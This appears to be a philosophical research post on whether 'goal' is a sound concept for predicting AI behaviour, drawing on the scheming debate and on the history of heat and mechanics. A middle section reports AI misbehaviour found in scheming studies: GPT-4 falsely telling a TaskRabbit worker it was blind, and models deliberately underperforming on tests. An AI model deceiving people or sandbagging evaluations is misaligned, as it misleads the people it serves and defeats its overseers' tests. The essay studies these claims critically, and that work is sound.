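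A similar argument followed *Agent foundations* (Alex_Altair, 2025), which compared the mathematical study of agents to computer science. Once people had the idea of a computing machine, they could work out, without experiments, much of what such machines can do. A critic replied that computation may be nearly unique among intuitive ideas in how neatly it became exact. A defender listed other cases in which thinking came first, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. The critic answered that experimenters then tested those ideas and rejected many others that had looked just as good. This is a fair answer, and it applies to any list of successful concepts, including the heat, energy, life and gene examples that defenders of "goal" like to cite.

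### Whether one word covers several properties

Grace can accept that goals exist and still object that the argument relies on more than one kind of goal-directedness. She identifies three reasons people expect advanced AI to be goal-directed. Buyers will pay for systems that can pursue an objective without supervision. Training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it. And "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. These pressures may favour different properties, and perhaps none favours what she calls a "zealous drive to control the universe".

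Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who help the company in ways nobody foresaw. Grace imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan, forecast and look for advantages, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their makers designed them to follow a different pattern of behaviour.

The pressure toward consistency may not lead where people expect either. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Its preferences run in a circle. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers the value of oranges to match pears:

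- Before: apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples
- After: apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples

This repair leaves the circle in place. Grace suspects that such repairs are less common than ones that help, and she thinks coherence arguments are broadly right that some pressure exists. But nobody has measured how strong that pressure is in a given system, or how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster.

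A pessimist can avoid the charge of shifting meanings by keeping to one meaning. Soares's "wanting" is a good candidate, since long projects seem to require persistence. But a system can be very persistent about finishing a bridge without trying to control everything that might help it finish.

### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further than Grace. They reject goal realism, the view that a system's goals are definite internal facts that cause its behaviour. They defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals summarizes patterns in behaviour and names no separate internal cause. On their account, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum these up as a goal.

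They were criticizing an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue others. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the subject, had argued that schemers can do well in training with a very wide range of goals, because they will fake good behaviour whatever their goals are. Systems that don't scheme need fairly specific goals to do as well. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

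Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. The functions that get those 992 right and nearly all the others wrong vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly, yet trained networks do generalize to problems they haven't seen. So we can't work out which functions training favours by counting them.

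Goal realism matters here because it might be used to defend the counting argument. Suppose an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Then the content of the slot explains the AI's behaviour, and someone could claim that counting possible goals is fair even though counting possible behaviours isn't. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this arrangement because it is inefficient. A system that is ready to pursue any goal has to store information that is useless for its present one, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for particular tasks.

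Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system might not be the goal that best describes what the system does. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation. A second program, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. The system contains a search and an objective, but its plans mostly reflect what the language model tends to propose. If the hospital asks for an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect the system to pick one that the scoring program wrongly rates as safe, such as telling staff to clean the room constantly and never operate. They don't expect a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because blackmail didn't distinguish safe plans from risky ones in the past cases.

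This is a good reason not to infer a system's behaviour from one of its parts. It is less reassuring about safety, since a hospital that never operates would harm its patients. The example also depends on a scoring program that only recognizes familiar features of plans. A system that could work out each plan's consequences might find unfamiliar ways to avoid lawsuits, and some of those could be worse than endless cleaning.

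In their most interesting argument, Belrose and Pope respond to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at black dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, say that Fodor wrongly assumed the frog has one precise inner goal, when evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

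But reductionists can also ask a practical version of the question about the frog's goal. If someone moves the frog to a tank where the black dots are lead pellets, will it eat them? A similar question arises for trained machines. Researchers trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead, as they found when they moved the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, though someone had to know that the coin's position was what to vary. The fix fits Belrose and Pope's view, because the system then learned the intended behaviour and not one of the countless strange ones that also fitted its training.

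Belrose and Pope accept some uses of the word "goal". They say that if an AI learns from examples of people pursuing something, we can usefully describe it as pursuing something similar. They acknowledge that it is unclear which of its learned patterns will guide its behavior in unfamiliar situations. Goals may also be harder to infer from the training data when developers reward a system for results and let it work out how to achieve them.

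One commenter objected that a goal might be a mechanism inside the system, so reducing goals to something simpler doesn't have to mean reducing them to behaviour. Belrose and Pope concede in a footnote that a general belief in reductionism doesn't settle this. The same commenter thought Belrose and Pope's view was mostly true of language models but false of humans. If the commenter is right about humans, at least one process has produced minds with more definite goals, and engineers might find another.

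### The same doubt about people

Philosophers had already raised this doubt about human beings. In 1981, Paul Churchland argued that our everyday talk of belief and desire is a theory, and probably a false one. He said it explains little about sleep, mental illness, learning, or how someone catches a ball while running. He added that it has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, and that people now apply it to fewer things than when they explained the weather by what the gods wanted. He thought neuroscientists might discard beliefs and desires as chemists discarded phlogiston.

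Critics objected that the view defeats itself, because someone who argues for it presumably believes it. Churchland answered with a parody in which a vitalist says it is absurd to deny that living things have a vital spirit, because anyone without one would be dead and unable to deny anything. The vitalist has assumed the theory in dispute, and Churchland thought his critics were doing the same. His reply blocks their objection, but a better one is that the everyday theory works. If a friend promises to meet your train on Thursday, she is usually there, and nobody could have predicted that by examining her brain.

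In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a more specific argument, which starts from how some neural networks store information:

1. Everyday psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate items with meanings, which cause behaviour one at a time or in combination. Suppose Alice wants to send some emails and also wants to talk to her assistant, and could do either at the office. It makes sense to say that she went because of the emails and that the other desire played no part.
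2. Some networks don't store information as separate items. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small one to judge sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The information was spread over all the connections, and each connection helped to store many sentences.
3. In such a network, it makes no sense to ask whether one stored sentence caused an answer while another stayed idle. Nor did they find a common feature that marked out the networks that "believed" dogs have fur. They trained a second network on one extra sentence, and its connection strengths differed throughout.
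4. So if human memory works like these networks, nothing in our heads fits the description in the first step.
5. The mismatch would be too great to count as learning something new about beliefs. It would mean that there are no beliefs, as everyday psychology conceives them.

The conclusion is conditional, and each premise has critics. Daniel Dennett rejected the picture of belief in the first premise. He held that people have beliefs and desires if treating them as though they do reliably predicts their behavior, whether or not the brain stores the beliefs separately. Others looked for order in the network's activity instead of its connections, and found that similar sentences produced similar patterns. Ramsey, Stich and Garon reasonably replied that a pattern of activity disappears in a moment, while a belief can last for years.

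Today's AI systems are neural networks, whether or not brains work the same way, so the argument applies to them more directly than to people. The argument doesn't show that they can't have goals, because we can learn little about the structure of a very large network from one with a few dozen parts. Researchers have to look inside the large ones to find out. But anyone who says that a machine acted because of one goal and not another is making the same assumption about it that we make about Alice.

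### The comparison with talking apes

Even if goals are real, scientists can see them where they don't exist. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming makes this error, repeating the mistakes of psychologists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and take the risk from AI seriously.

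Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Observers were thrilled, but they collected such moments without counting how often these combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. When he recorded and analysed Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. In his longest "sentence", of sixteen signs, Nim repeatedly begged for an orange. He seemed to have learned that signing a lot brings food. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

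Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated descriptions of what the systems did. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. As for controls, one well-known paper reported that models can deliberately underperform on tests, but the researchers had instructed or trained them to do so, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.

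The complaint about theory is the most relevant to the word "goal". In many experiments, researchers give a model one aim, then expose it to a conflicting one, and report that it sometimes acts on the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that scheming. If the only difference between the two cases is the frightening story, the experiment hasn't shown that the model has a hidden goal.

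They also object to phrases such as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", and compare a model to an actor. An actor who convincingly plays a gangster may break a rival's knees on stage, but this tells us little about what the actor wants or will do offstage.

Evan Hubinger, who had worked on several of the criticized papers, welcomed most of this. He agreed that showing that a model has a tendency requires controls, because researchers can produce almost any tendency by asking for it. He thought controls matter less when the aim is to find any failure at all, since one clear violation refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. But he firmly rejected the objection to mental language, and thought the actor comparison supported his side. He argued that if a model plays characters that have beliefs and desires, it is appropriate to describe what those characters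 want, and that the helpful assistant matters most, because it is the character people usually meet. Another commenter noted that deceiving someone means trying to make them believe what you don't, so nobody can define deception without mental terms.

This reply seems right about the vocabulary, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that such terms are sometimes reasonable. But if the goal belongs to a character the AI is playing rather than to the AI itself, a new prompt may replace it, so there is less reason to expect it to persist from one situation to the next. An AI playing a character may still have real access to someone's email, whereas an actor's gun is only a prop. The AI can therefore do harm whether the goal is its own or the character's, but a long-term plan needs a goal that lasts.

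Summerfield and colleagues also grant that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI systems are improving quickly. An experiment that found no scheming would therefore be weak evidence about later systems.

### Whether "it has a goal" explains anything

Critics can apply Yudkowsky's test for empty explanations to his own vocabulary. In his 2007 essay on mysterious answers, whose main example is vital force, he gave four signs of such an explanation. It stops people's curiosity without telling them what to expect. It has no moving parts, only a blank substance or force. The people who offer it take pride in ordinary science's failure to explain the phenomenon, and the phenomenon is still a mystery afterwards. He similarly complained that phlogiston could explain any result after the fact, though historians have reason to question that. In another essay from the same year,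 he suggested replacing the suspect word with "magic" to see whether the sentence tells you any less.

Suppose a delivery robot goes down the main corridor to room 12 every morning. One observer says its goal is to reach room 12, and another says it repeats a fixed series of movements. They disagree about what will happen if someone blocks the corridor, since only the first observer expects a detour. Here people can use the word "goal" to predict what the robot will do, which they could not do with "magic". But if the robot stops at the barrier and the first observer decides that its goal must have been to reach the barrier, the word no longer helps anyone predict what the robot will do.

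If maximizing a utility function is enough to have a goal, then every system has one. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. The system maximizes that function perfectly. A rock has a goal in this sense, so saying that an AI has some goal or other doesn't help predict what it will do.

Whether "goal" refers to parts inside a machine depends on how people use the word. It can describe a pattern in the robot's behaviour and leave the mechanism open. It can also name an internal cause of that behaviour, which does require parts. In the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, these are a search through possible plans and a stored objective that ranks them. Someone could look inside the machine and fail to find these parts, so the claim that it has a goal in this second sense is meaningful but may be false.

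The sign about pride doesn't fit the pessimists, who treat their own ignorance as a reason for alarm. The sign about lingering mystery fits them a little better, because knowing that Stockfish is trying to win helps you predict that it will punish a blunder but doesn't tell you how it chooses its moves.

So "it has a goal" tells people what to expect when the speaker names the goal and knows roughly what the system can do. The pessimists say that nobody can know in advance what an advanced AI will want, so they need another way to predict its behavior. They use instrumental convergence, the claim that it will protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal. This does tell people what to expect, but it can't hold for every goal that a utility function can describe, since even a rock can be given a utility function, and a rock gathers no resources. The pessimists have to say which kinds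 of goal they mean and argue that training will produce them.

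## The view that the words will be kept but change their meaning

Researchers might keep the word "goal" but change its meaning, as zoologists did with "fish", in which case it would share the fate of neither "fire" nor "phlogiston". Several philosophers think that many everyday concepts end up this way. If "goal" does too, then even after showing that AI systems have goals, we will still need to find out which of our present beliefs about goals are true of them.

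### Between vindication and elimination

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, treat vindication and elimination as two ends of a continuum. Their subject is morality, but their main example is Mediterranean astronomy around AD 200. Almost all of its general beliefs were false, and people counted the sun and moon, but not the Earth, as planets. Yet they used the sky to navigate, keep calendars and tell the time, and they succeeded because their beliefs depended on what the sky actually did. If day length had varied differently with the seasons, they would have noticed.

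Seventeenth-century beliefs about witches are at the far end. The signs people used to identify witches matched nothing in the world, and burning people as witches never saved a harvest. A food taboo in some Amazonian tribes is harder to place. Pregnant women there avoid fish that eat other fish, which happen to contain high concentrations of toxins. The taboo protects the women, but only from those fish. Sterelny and Fraser would give the tribes more credit if their members could also recognize the toxins in other foods. By this standard, a concept earns credit if it guides people successfully in varied situations, even if their theory of it is poor. Sterelny and Fraser think even phlogiston was very likely a mixed case.

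Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, find a similar range when one scientific theory replaces another. At the smooth end, the new theory keeps the old one's objects under a new description, as when physicists identified light with electromagnetic waves. In intermediate cases, the old objects survive only in a modified form. At the other end, chemists dropped phlogiston because nothing in Lavoisier's oxygen theory corresponded to it. *Collapse of the New Wave* quotes Paul Churchland's remark that a reduction may be "smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between".

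Newton treated a body's mass and length as belonging to the body alone, but in Einstein's special relativity they depend on the frame of reference. At everyday speeds the difference is too small to notice. Newton's formula for momentum is off by less than one part in a trillion for an airliner, but at nine-tenths of the speed of light it gives less than half the correct value. Engineers are right to keep using Newton's concepts for airliners, but nobody could have learned from watching cannonballs where those concepts would fail.

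Paul Churchland expects scientists to abandon the concepts of belief and desire, as chemists abandoned phlogiston. McCauley objects in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology* that this comparison confuses two kinds of relation between theories. Phlogiston and oxygen belonged to successive theories of burning, so chemists had to choose between them. Psychology and neuroscience describe people at different levels, and scientists may keep both even if they match badly. Similarly, an account of a neural network's goals might still be useful even if researchers had a full account of its connections.

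A concept can also split into several. Botanists don't use the category "weed", though nobody doubts that dandelions exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths wants psychologists to drop "emotion" for a similar reason. He thinks the word covers automatic states such as fear, more reflective ones such as jealousy, and others that culture creates, and that these have very different mechanisms. "Gene" also came to cover several things. If "goal" splits like this, Grace will have been right that the word covers several properties.

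### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett developed a middle position for beliefs and desires. He calls the everyday way of predicting people the intentional stance, in which you assume that someone has certain beliefs and desires and expect them to do what makes sense given both. If you throw a brick at a man, you don't need to trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals through his nerves to predict that he will duck.

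Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers the objection that this proves only that desires are a useful fiction. He describes a grid of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes broad stripes, but some dots are the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One could instead send the rule for the stripes and a record of the errors. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

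Suppose it takes 60 bits to state the rule and the number of errors. Ten bits can identify any of the 900 dots, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If nine dots are wrong, the description takes 60 + 9 × 10 = 150 bits, a large saving. If 90 are wrong, it takes 960 bits and the saving disappears. But listing the errors one by one wastes bits, partly because a list also specifies an order. The sender and receiver can instead number every possible set of 90 wrong dots in advance, so the sender transmits only the number of the right set. That number takes log₂ C(900, 90) bits, or about 418, where C(900, 90) is the number of possible sets.

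| Wrong dots | Rule plus a list of errors | Rule plus the number of the error set | Dot by dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 150 bits | 130 bits | 900 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 960 bits | 478 bits | 900 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,310 bits | 785 bits | 900 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,560 bits | 955 bits | 900 bits |

So the stripes are still real when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, the rule is no better than a coin toss, and stating it only makes the description longer. The figure of 60 bits is invented, and the length of a description depends on the code used to write it. Martínez has helped develop a more exact test based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other data.

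"Stripes, with a quarter of the dots wrong" is a good enough description for many purposes, because nobody needs to know exactly which dots are wrong. "She wants coffee" is a similar description of a colleague who usually heads for the kitchen but sometimes stops to chat.

A great many patterns will meet this low standard, but some popular ones won't. Dennett points out that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

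Dennett takes an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer who realized what it was could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The rule for the cells contains nothing about chess, but "it is trying to checkmate" would be far shorter than a cell-by-cell description of what happens.

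### Goals without a goal slot

This account helps the pessimists' case, because Dennett doesn't think a real goal needs the "goal slot" that Belrose and Pope considered unlikely. He made a second set of striped pictures by scattering black dots thickly around five positions and thinly between them. He then repeatedly placed a small window at random on each picture and gave every dot inside it the majority colour. Fairly sharp stripes appeared, though no part of the process contained the rule "ten black, ten white". Birds' wings likewise fit the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

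Dennett also rejects the idea that such a goal would be a mere summary with no power to cause anything. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour. He counts a reliable difference of this kind as a cause, even if nobody can match the belief to a particular structure in the brain. That seems right, so a researcher who finds no specific part of an AI that stores a goal hasn't shown that the AI has no goals.

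The pessimists get much less help with prediction outside the observed range. The rule for the stripes saves bits on the 900 dots in the picture. To predict dot 901, we also have to assume that whatever made the picture will carry on in the same way. In the video game experiment, for example, "collect the coin" and "go right" fitted the system's behaviour equally well until the researchers moved the coin.

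Dennett thinks two conflicting accounts of a person's beliefs and desires can be equally good, with no deeper fact to make one of them the true account. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella, in different ways. Each predicts her well over the years and dismisses the failed predictions as noise. But Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Dennett says, Jones's interpretation may have been just as good overall.

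Two engineers could likewise agree about nearly everything an AI does and disagree about whether it would resist being shut down. Dennett grants that we might have been able to predict what Ella did from a detailed study of her brain, though we would have to give up the intentional stance and its convenience. For an AI, giving them up would be worthwhile if such a study were possible.

A pessimist can answer that training on long and varied projects keeps widening the range of situations in which the goal description works. That would be evidence, especially if the description kept working in situations unlike those in training. But it would come from outside Dennett's account, which doesn't require a pattern to continue.

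### Intelligence and physical strength

Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, similarly defends "intelligence". He was replying to the charge that people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly must think of intelligence as a perfect essence. Alexander calls concepts "bundles of useful correlations". If he says that Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. These abilities correlate so reliably that one word can cover them all.

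The word "strength" has limits. If Mike Tyson boxes better than Arnold Schwarzenegger but Schwarzenegger lifts more, there may be no answer to who is stronger. And if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength, and neither helped anyone win fights, people could reasonably stop talking about strength.

Alexander thinks the abilities we call intelligence are correlated about as closely as those we call strength. He gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The pattern also appears across AI models, since GPT-4 outscored GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both parts of the test.

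This is a sensible defence of the word, but such correlations depend on what is compared. People's arms and legs tend to be strong together because they share a body, and so have the same age, health and hormones. A crane can lift far more than Tyson but cannot box. Alexander recognises that the correlation needs explaining, and argues that larger networks with more training data get better at many mental tasks at once.

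"Goal" would need similar support. Someone would have to measure how closely persistence, planning and resistance to interference go together in trained machines.

### Whether any fact could settle it

Stich was one of the three philosophers who argued in 1990 that there might be no beliefs. A year later, Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, identified a gap in arguments of this kind. Suppose scientists show that most of what people say about beliefs is false. People might still have beliefs and be badly wrong about them. To conclude that there are none, we need a theory of what makes a word refer to something, and the two obvious candidates give absurd results:

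- If a word refers only to things that fit almost everything people say about them, modest errors are enough to eliminate something. Every theory probably contains some errors, so almost nothing we believe in would exist.
- If a word refers to whatever people originally attached it to, however badly they described it, elimination becomes nearly impossible. We could say that phlogiston exists, that we now call it oxygen, and that the old chemists were wrong about most of its properties.

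Stich had once expected the right theory to lie somewhere between these. He came to think that no theory is right for such cases, because philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, and those intuitions don't settle these cases. He suggests taking a theory you believe and imagining that scientists replace its claims one after another. In his experience, most people reach a point where they can't say whether the old word still refers to anything, though he admits that he doesn't have the data to establish this.

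If he is right, there may often be no fact about whether scientists revised a concept or eliminated it. Some cases are still clear. Physicists never concluded that there was no such thing as light, and psychiatrists have found nothing they could sensibly identify with demons. The doubt applies to cases in between, which may include "goal".

Stich thinks it is worth asking how much of what people say with the words of everyday psychology is false, but pointless to ask whether those words really refer. This is good advice for the debate about AI, because the argument for catastrophe relies on particular claims about goals, such as instrumental convergence. Researchers may keep the word "goal" and still find that instrumental convergence does not hold for many of the systems they build.

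### Where the three views part

People who trust these words, people who doubt them and people who expect to revise them can accept most of the same examples. They disagree about four questions:

1. Did the informal concepts produce the early successes? Defenders need "heat" to have helped the people who used it. If careful measurement or trial and error did the work, those successes say little for reasoning with undefined words.
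2. Did the discarded concepts fail to predict? If phlogiston and the ether also led scientists to correct predictions, defenders can't rely on predictive success alone.
3. What separates the concepts that lasted from those that didn't? A difference that scientists could have seen at the time would give us a test to apply to AI now. One that is visible only in hindsight would not.
4. Where do "optimization" and "goal" fall? They may fall in different places, since engineers can already write down exactly what a training algorithm optimizes, but not what the trained system will pursue.

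## What let heat and energy support predictions before thermodynamics

Physicists worked out thermodynamics, the exact theory of heat and work, around 1850. People had already made correct predictions about machines and hot bodies, some as early as the sixteenth century. Heat and energy are therefore the best precedents for reasoning with the concept "goal" before there is a theory of goals. How much these precedents help depends on what produced the predictions.

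### Stevin's wreath of spheres

In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin worked out the force pulling a weight down a slope by assuming that perpetual motion is impossible. Van Dyck counts the proof among Stevin's strikingly innovative additions to the mechanics of Archimedes (*Causality and the Reduction to Art of Simon Stevin's Mechanics*).

The proof, which Stevin's *Inclined plane* gives in English translation, concerns a triangular block standing on a level base. One of its sloping sides is twice as long as the other. Stevin drapes a wreath of fourteen equal, evenly spaced spheres over the block, so that four lie on the long slope, two lie on the short slope, and eight hang in a loop underneath. He then argues as follows:

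1. The loop underneath is symmetrical, with four spheres on each side, so it pulls equally both ways.
2. Suppose the four spheres on the long slope pull harder than the two on the short one. The wreath will start to slide down the long side.
3. As it slides, each sphere moves into a place that another has just left. The wreath looks exactly as it did before, so the imbalance remains and the wreath turns for ever.
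4. Stevin calls this absurd. The same reasoning rules out sliding the other way, so four spheres on the long slope must balance two on the short one.

Each sphere on the long slope therefore pulls half as hard as each sphere on the short one. If the short side is vertical, the spheres on it hang, so on a slope twice as long as it is high, a 10 kg weight balances a hanging weight of 5 kg. A modern physicist would derive this from energy. When the 10 kg weight slides two metres down the slope, it drops by one metre and lifts the 5 kg weight by two, and 10 × 1 = 5 × 2.

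Stevin could not have learned this by watching a real wreath, because friction might hold it still even if the pulls were slightly unequal. MathPages' *Wonder En Is Gheen Wonder* therefore describes the proof as a thought experiment. Stevin didn't claim to have tested the wreath, only that it could not turn for ever.

Stevin mentions no failed machines in support of his premise. In *Prelude to the Epoch of Galileo*, the nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell guesses that Stevin, if challenged, would have appealed to a basic conviction about weight, that a chain moving under its own weight must be moving toward some particular position.

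More than two centuries later, the French engineer Sadi Carnot did appeal to the record of attempts at perpetual motion, all of which had failed (*Reflections on the motive power of heat*, 1824). Inventors had recently built batteries that they hoped would never deteriorate, but the batteries always did when they ran for long. Carnot also clarified the premise that perpetual motion is impossible. "Perpetual motion" can mean motion that never stops, as when a frictionless wreath keeps turning after a push, or it can mean a machine that creates unlimited power from nothing. Stevin needs to assume only that nobody can build such a machine, since his unbalanced wreath would start from rest and drive itself.

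By 1775 the French Royal Academy of Sciences was confident enough in the impossibility of perpetual motion to stop examining proposed machines. It stopped examining attempts to square the circle at the same time, a decision whose history Jacob (2005) describes in *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy*. After that, the Academy could no longer add to the record of failed machines. But a working machine would have made its inventor rich without the Academy's approval, so people kept trying and failing to build one.

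So people recognized the impossibility that Yudkowsky contrasted with his own view of AI long before thermodynamics. They did so without the concept of energy, since hardly anyone used the word in physics at the time. Carnot wrote of "motive power", which he measured by multiplying a weight by the height to which an engine could raise it.

### How much heat, and how hot

Heat is a better test of the precedent because people used the word constantly, though it misled some of them. The Dutch scientists Herman Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek knew that a thermometer gives the same reading for everything that has stood long enough in one room. They concluded that a cubic foot of gold contains the same quantity of heat as a cubic foot of air or feathers.

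The Scottish chemist Joseph Black began to doubt such ideas around 1760. In *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, he says that Boerhaave and Musschenbroek had confused the quantity of heat in a body with its intensity, which a thermometer measures. His evidence included an experiment in which Daniel Fahrenheit, at Boerhaave's request, had mixed water with mercury.

When equal volumes of water at 100 and 150 degrees are mixed, the result is 125 degrees. If mercury replaces the warmer water, Black says, the result is only 120. The mercury has cooled by 30 degrees and the water has warmed by 20, but the water has gained the same amount of heat that the mercury lost. So a volume of mercury needs 20/30, or two-thirds, as much heat as the same volume of water to warm by one degree.

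This ratio also settles what other mixtures will do. If the water starts at 150 degrees and the mercury at 100, the mixture should reach

(1 × 150 + ⅔ × 100) ÷ (1 + ⅔) = 130 degrees.

Three volumes of mercury should affect the final temperature as much as two volumes of water, so mixing them in that proportion should give a temperature halfway between the starting ones, whichever liquid is hotter. Fahrenheit had found this, and Black's other figures illustrate the same ratio. Mercury would then have two-thirds the heat capacity of an equal volume of water. Modern measurements put the ratio nearer 0.45, but the method of calculation is still correct.

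Black's distinction also explained an experiment in which George Martine set equal volumes of mercury and water in front of a fire. Mercury is more than thirteen times as dense as water. Many people thought that the heat needed to warm a body depended on how much matter it contained, so they expected the mercury to take thirteen or fourteen times as long to warm as the water, but it warmed almost twice as fast.

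Black found that ice absorbs a large amount of heat as it melts, without getting warmer. People had assumed that ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to become water. Black pointed out that if so, a thaw would melt whole snowfields within minutes, causing terrible floods. He put a lump of ice at 32°F into an equal quantity of water at 176°F. If melting needed no extra heat, the mixture should have settled near 104°F. Instead he got water on the point of freezing. The warm water had lost 176 − 32 = 144 degrees of heat, all of which went into melting the ice. Black called this hidden heat "latent". The biographical entry *Black, Joseph* gives his figures as 140 degrees for melting ice and about 1,000 for turning water into steam.

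Black used the same idea to explain another of Fahrenheit's experiments. Still water can stay liquid several degrees below freezing, but if someone shakes it, part of it suddenly freezes and the rest becomes warmer. This is hard to explain if freezing is just the loss of a little more heat. With latent heat, we can even estimate how much ice forms. Water 7 degrees below freezing needs 7 degrees of heat to get back to the freezing point, and each portion that freezes releases about 144 degrees, so roughly a twentieth should freeze, which is consistent with Black's statement that only a small part does.

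Black was not the first to notice that materials differ in their capacity for heat, as Le Moyne College's introduction to his work points out, but he explained it with unusual clarity. In *Heat*, Fenby (1987) quotes the view that the modern science of heat began when someone clearly separated heat from temperature. Black made that distinction without knowing what heat was. He often called it "the matter of heat", but his mixing calculations need only the premise that one body gains whatever heat the other loses. The calculations didn't work until he had divided the everyday concept into heat and temperature.

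### A correct speed of sound from a fluid that doesn't exist

Many of Black's successors believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and which nothing could create or destroy. Although no such fluid exists, physicists who believed in it correctly explained why Isaac Newton's calculated speed of sound was too low.

Sound travels through air as a series of compressions. Newton calculated its speed as the square root of the air's pressure divided by its density, v = √(P/ρ). A worked example in *Newton's formula for speed of sound in a gas* (2008) gives about 280 metres per second at 0 °C, but the measured speed is 332. Newton knew his answer was too low and tried unsuccessfully to explain why.

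In *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained why sound travels faster than Newton had calculated. He reasoned that when air warms and is free to expand, some of the caloric raises its temperature and the rest becomes latent as the air spreads out. When a sound wave squeezes the air again, this latent caloric is released and warms it. The vibrations are too fast for the heat to escape, so the air pushes back harder than Newton had assumed, which makes the wave travel faster.

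Laplace corrected the calculated speed of sound by multiplying it by √γ. Here γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree when it can expand, divided by the heat needed when its volume is fixed. For air, γ is about 1.4, so the corrected speed is 280 × √1.4 ≈ 331 m/s.

Laplace didn't have such a good value for γ. He had to work it out from other people's experiments on heat and an assumption about how much caloric air contains. His calculation was for air at 6 °C, and French academicians had measured the speed of sound at that temperature as about 337 metres per second. For comparison, the table includes a slightly later value for γ, which Carnot quotes from experiments by Gay-Lussac and Welter.

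| Value of γ | Where it came from | Speed at 6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newton's formula, with no warming | 282 m/s |
| 1.5 | Laplace, from experiments on heat | 345 m/s |
| 1.375 | Gay-Lussac and Welter | 331 m/s |
| 1.425 | Laplace, working back from the speed of sound | 337 m/s |

The last row matches the measured speed exactly because Laplace chose that value of γ to fit, so it doesn't test his correction. The two rows above it do, and both come within 3% of the measured speed, while Newton's figure was about 16% too low. Whewell, in *History of Acoustics*, says that more exact experiments later confirmed the correction.

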